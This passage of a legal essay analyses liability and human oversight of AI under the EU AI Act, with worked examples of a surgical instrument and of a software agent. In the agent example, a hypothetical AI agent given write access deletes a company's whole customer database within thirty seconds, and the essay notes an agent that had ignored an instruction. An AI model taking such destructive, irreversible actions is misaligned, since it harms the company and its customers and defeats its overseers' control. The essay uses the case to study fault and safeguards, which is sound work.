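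| Before | Deployer | Train staff on how the system fails, and give them time to supervise it | It sets their workload |
| Before | Maker | Test whether ordinary users can catch the system's failures, and tell buyers what it can't do | It designed the system and has the test results |
| At | Operator | Hand over no more control than the task needs, and check that the system has taken it | This limits the damage if the system fails |
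| At | Deployer | Prevent untrained staff or unsuitable tasks from getting through | It controls who has access |
| At | Maker | Make the system refuse unsuitable tasks, unless refusing is more dangerous | The system can check some conditions faster than a person can |
| After | Operator | Watch and intervene when she realistically can | She can't prevent what she has no time to notice |
| After | Deployer | Check how staff and system perform, and stop using the system if it becomes unsafe | It sees many uses, while each operator sees only her own |
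| After | Maker | Limit the harm from the moment the system takes control, and fix known failures | The system reacts fastest, and only the maker can redesign it |

These duties overlap, and one party's failure shouldn't excuse another's. A hospital that makes a nurse supervise six machines at once can't escape liability by pointing out that she missed a warning on one of them.

### What Article 14 requires

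Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, such as in hiring or policing, or because it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. Cars have their own approval rules, so the article doesn't apply to them directly.

The current text of *Article 14*, as given by the European Commission, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. Makers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

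Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also suspend a system they have reason to think is unsafe, and keep its logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk products, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), shows that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was out by October 2026.

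Some systems may be exempt from Article 14 even after those dates. A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The Commission can also limit how the article applies to products whose own safety laws give at least equivalent protection, which could affect medical devices. But the law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so a maker can't avoid the rules just by adding a person.

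### Is it enough to name an overseer?

Suppose a hospital names a nurse to oversee a machine that can injure a patient within half a second, but she needs two seconds to stop it. On the most natural reading of Article 14, appointing her isn't enough, because oversight isn't effective if nobody could press the stop button in time.

No court has decided the point, and the maker could point out that the article sets no number of seconds and requires only what is "appropriate and proportionate" to enable the overseer. If the machine's errors are small and reversible, the nurse might oversee it well enough by stopping it after the first one, but she can't if the first error can kill.

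Sometimes the fault will be the hospital's. A machine might give ten seconds' warning, which is enough for a nurse standing beside it but not for one watching six machines in different rooms. In the second case, the maker may have complied with Article 14 while the hospital failed to give the nurse the necessary support.

The requirement about automation bias is weaker than it looks, because people can know about a bias and still have it. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, cites a 2016 experiment in which people in a simulated fire followed a guide robot that had already malfunctioned, instead of leaving by a clearly marked exit. (Htin is a lawyer who specialises in AI governance.)

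Article 14 could help an injured person get damages, though it doesn't itself provide for them. A patient could argue that Article 14 is one of the mandatory safety rules whose breach creates a presumption of defect under the new Product Liability Directive, and that the system breached it because nobody could stop the system in time.

### What is the human there to do?

Oversight can serve different purposes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes nine roles for a "human in the loop", meaning a person involved in a particular algorithmic decision. The person may be there to correct errors, cope when the system fails or slow it down. Others give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects or take responsibility for it. The remaining roles are to connect the system with its users, show that a human was involved, and preserve somebody's job.

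Someone who explains a decision to the person affected may have days to do it. Someone who corrects a machine during an operation has to see the error and act at once. Someone who takes responsibility needs no power over the outcome, which makes the role dangerous to fill. If a court judges her as though she had been there to correct errors, she becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Crootof and her co-authors also describe a "MABA-MABA trap" ("men are better at" and "machines are better at"). Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses without considering how the two will affect each other. In the takeover experiments, for example, capable drivers became slower after supervising a machine. Crootof and her co-authors would regulate the person and the machine as one system, much as Robertson would judge the driver and the car together.

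Deployers could record the overseer's role in advance, so that after an accident a court could ask whether she had the time, information and authority to perform it.

### Who has to prove that oversight could work?

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) argues that companies sometimes put a person in the loop as legal protection. If someone is hurt, the maker can blame human error. Its contracts can also require customers to supervise an AI they can't understand. Tschider would shift liability to the people "outside the loop" who design, test and manage these systems.

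Such a shield protects makers much better against injured operators than against injured bystanders. An operator's own fault reduces or bars her claim against the maker, but a bystander can still collect the full loss from the maker where joint liability applies. A rule that ignored operators altogether would go too far, since some hand over control carelessly.

Htin would keep negligence law but define each company's duties more clearly. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around what people can do, especially in high-risk uses. It would also have to train staff on how the system fails. The maker would have to prove that people could oversee its tool. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the maker negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk.

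It makes sense to put this burden on the maker, which knows the system best. But proof that the maker followed a standard is weak evidence that a person could have stopped a particular failure, because a maker could have complete paperwork for a machine that gives its overseer half a second to react.

The maker could get better evidence from drills, by introducing faults without warning and counting how many ordinary users stop the machine in time. If 40 of 50 nurses did, a hospital could reasonably rely on them as one safeguard among several. But if only three did, it would be unfair to blame the nurse on duty for missing a real fault.

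### Would people stop checking?

One objection is that operators will check less carefully if the law expects less of them. Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after other safeguards, so an inattentive overseer may remove the last safeguard. People also catch some of machines' mistakes, as an attentive operator in Tempe probably would have.

It isn't clear how large this benefit usually is. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI but may make the results less accurate. If so, a human check could make a system look safer than it is.

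Still, the objection is a good argument against giving overseers immunity. Immunity would protect a nurse who left the room as fully as one who watched closely but reacted too slowly. Ordinary negligence law already treats them differently. The nurse who left breached her duty, but her absence didn't cause the injury if staying would have made no difference. Her employer could still discipline her for leaving.

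The threat of liability can't make people react faster than they are able to, and it may push them into worse decisions. Htin describes social workers who use predictive software in child welfare cases. People blame these workers for ignoring the data if they override the software and a tragedy follows, but also blame them if they follow the software and it discriminates.

### A surgeon hands over a cut

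Suppose a surgeon lets an AI-controlled instrument make a cut, and it strays towards an artery 5 millimetres away at 10 millimetres a second. The instrument can stop instantly, but the surgeon needs 1.5 seconds to notice the error and react. The instrument reaches the artery in half a second, so she can't prevent the injury however closely she watches.

The maker could have given her more time by making the instrument slower. If m is the distance to the artery and r is her response time, the highest speed at which she can stop it is:

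v = m / r

That is 5/1.5, or about 3.3 millimetres a second. At that speed, the whole cut would take 60 seconds instead of 20. Under the Hand test, an extra 40 seconds is a small burden compared with the risk to an artery, unless the patient is in immediate danger. A careful maker would set an even lower speed to allow for surgeons who need more time. If the maker chose the higher speed and relied on the surgeon as a safeguard, it should bear a large share of the fault.

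The surgeon remains responsible for deciding to hand over control. If she could already see that the instrument was out of position, she was careless to start it, and being unable to stop it afterwards is no defence.

Extra time doesn't help a person who can't recognise the AI's mistake. Htin discusses a hospital that uses AI to find tumours of a kind doctors have never seen, from image patterns that people can't detect. Htin argues that the burden of checking those patterns approaches infinity in the Hand test. That is a good reason not to blame a doctor for missing a false result, but the hospital could have taken other precautions, such as ordering a biopsy before anyone operated.

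*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) contrasts a driver who chooses to use an automated car with a patient who doesn't know that a hospital is using AI on her. The patient had no control over the risk, so her damages shouldn't be reduced because the surgeon or the hospital was careless. If the surgeon is an employee, the hospital will usually have to pay for the surgeon's negligence as well as its own, but the division of blame between them still matters to the surgeon's career.

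Herbosch argues that tort law needs targeted changes to deal with AI, not an overhaul. Courts already decide medical cases where it is unclear whether a treatment affected a patient's recovery, and Herbosch thinks they can extend the same solutions to AI. The surgical example supports this view, because to divide the fault a court would mainly need to know how fast the instrument moved, how quickly surgeons respond and what the maker's tests had shown.

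### A software agent with write access

Herbosch defines an AI agent broadly as a system that acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Suppose an engineer asks one to fix a fault in her company's customer database. She gives it permission to change and delete records, and thirty seconds later they are gone. The agent issued 20 commands a second, or 600 in total. If she needed five seconds to read each command, she could have checked only six of them.

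So it matters little whether she was watching. Her useful choices came before she gave the agent access, when she could have made it work on a copy of the database or limited it to the faulty records. Both precautions take little effort, and the first would have prevented the loss. The short interval matters mainly because it helps show what she knew when she handed over control. If the agent had ignored an instruction an hour earlier, giving it access to live data was much more careless.

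The company may also be at fault for not keeping a recent backup. With one, it might have lost an afternoon's work instead of its customer records. If it sues the maker, that failure should reduce its damages.

The maker's share of the fault depends on whether a reasonable alternative design would have required approval before deleting live data. Requiring approval for every command wouldn't achieve much, because an engineer who gets 600 requests will soon approve them without reading them. If the agent asked only about commands it couldn't undo, she might get three requests and could consider each one carefully. This is a sensible way to use a person to slow a system down.

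The law offers less protection here than in the surgical case. An agent that maintains a database wouldn't normally be high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 wouldn't apply. Strict liability wouldn't help the company much either, since English law rarely applies it to standalone software and only individuals can claim under the new EU directive. The company would have to rely on negligence or its contract with the maker. As Tschider points out, contracts can limit what the maker owes.

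The company chose the agent and agreed to the terms, like the driver in Herbosch's comparison, but its customers did neither. A court should treat them as bystanders, although they may struggle to show a loss that the law compensates. Existing liability rules seem to need more change for this kind of harm than for physical injuries.

### When the handover is a standing permission

Many AI agents get permission from a company once and then act thousands of times over several months. If an agent deletes the records on day 90, counting the seconds since the handover isn't useful. A rule that moved responsibility to the maker after ten seconds would protect the operator almost every time. The last clear chance doctrine would also tend to favour her, since the agent acts last.

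When a person gives an AI agent standing permission to act, the duty to hand over control carefully becomes a duty to keep reviewing that decision. In the Tennessee case about the borrowed car, the court judged the lender as of the time he gave up control. Someone who leaves an agent with access is more like a lender who can take the car back at any time. She should reconsider the permission after a failure or a change of task, and also when the maker replaces the underlying model, because the new version may behave differently from the one she approved. The maker should announce such changes early enough for customers to test them.

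Chiodo and his co-authors distinguish three ways of involving a human. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only stop the machine. In "endpoint action", the machine does its work and the person makes the final choice. In "involved interaction", the person and the machine pass the work back and forth. They think the last arrangement has the greatest potential for safety, though its results are harder to predict and explain. If an agent finishes an action before anyone can react, a person can't really do even trivial monitoring of that action.

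A person can still oversee such an agent by limiting how much harm it can do before someone notices. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50, at no more than 20 a minute, and staff take up to 15 minutes to notice a problem and switch it off. The most the shop can lose in that time is:

loss = size of each action × rate × response time

If a shop's AI can issue 20 refunds a minute of up to $50 each, and staff take 15 minutes to respond, the shop could lose $15,000. If that is too much, the shop could cut the limit to two refunds a minute, which would reduce the possible loss to $1,500. A court could check these figures after an accident. Oversight of a fast system could then count as "effective" if the possible loss is tolerable given how quickly staff really respond.

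The deployer can delay actions that are hard to reverse. For example, an agent might queue deletions before making them permanent. If staff check the queue once a day and need an hour to review it, the delay has to be at least 25 hours, because a deletion could arrive just after a check.

Some systems have to act too quickly for a person to supervise each action, such as software that blocks a cyberattack within milliseconds. A court shouldn't blame an operator for failing to do so. It should look instead at how the maker tested the software, what limits the deployer set, and whether anyone reviewed the software's permission to act without approval when there was reason to.
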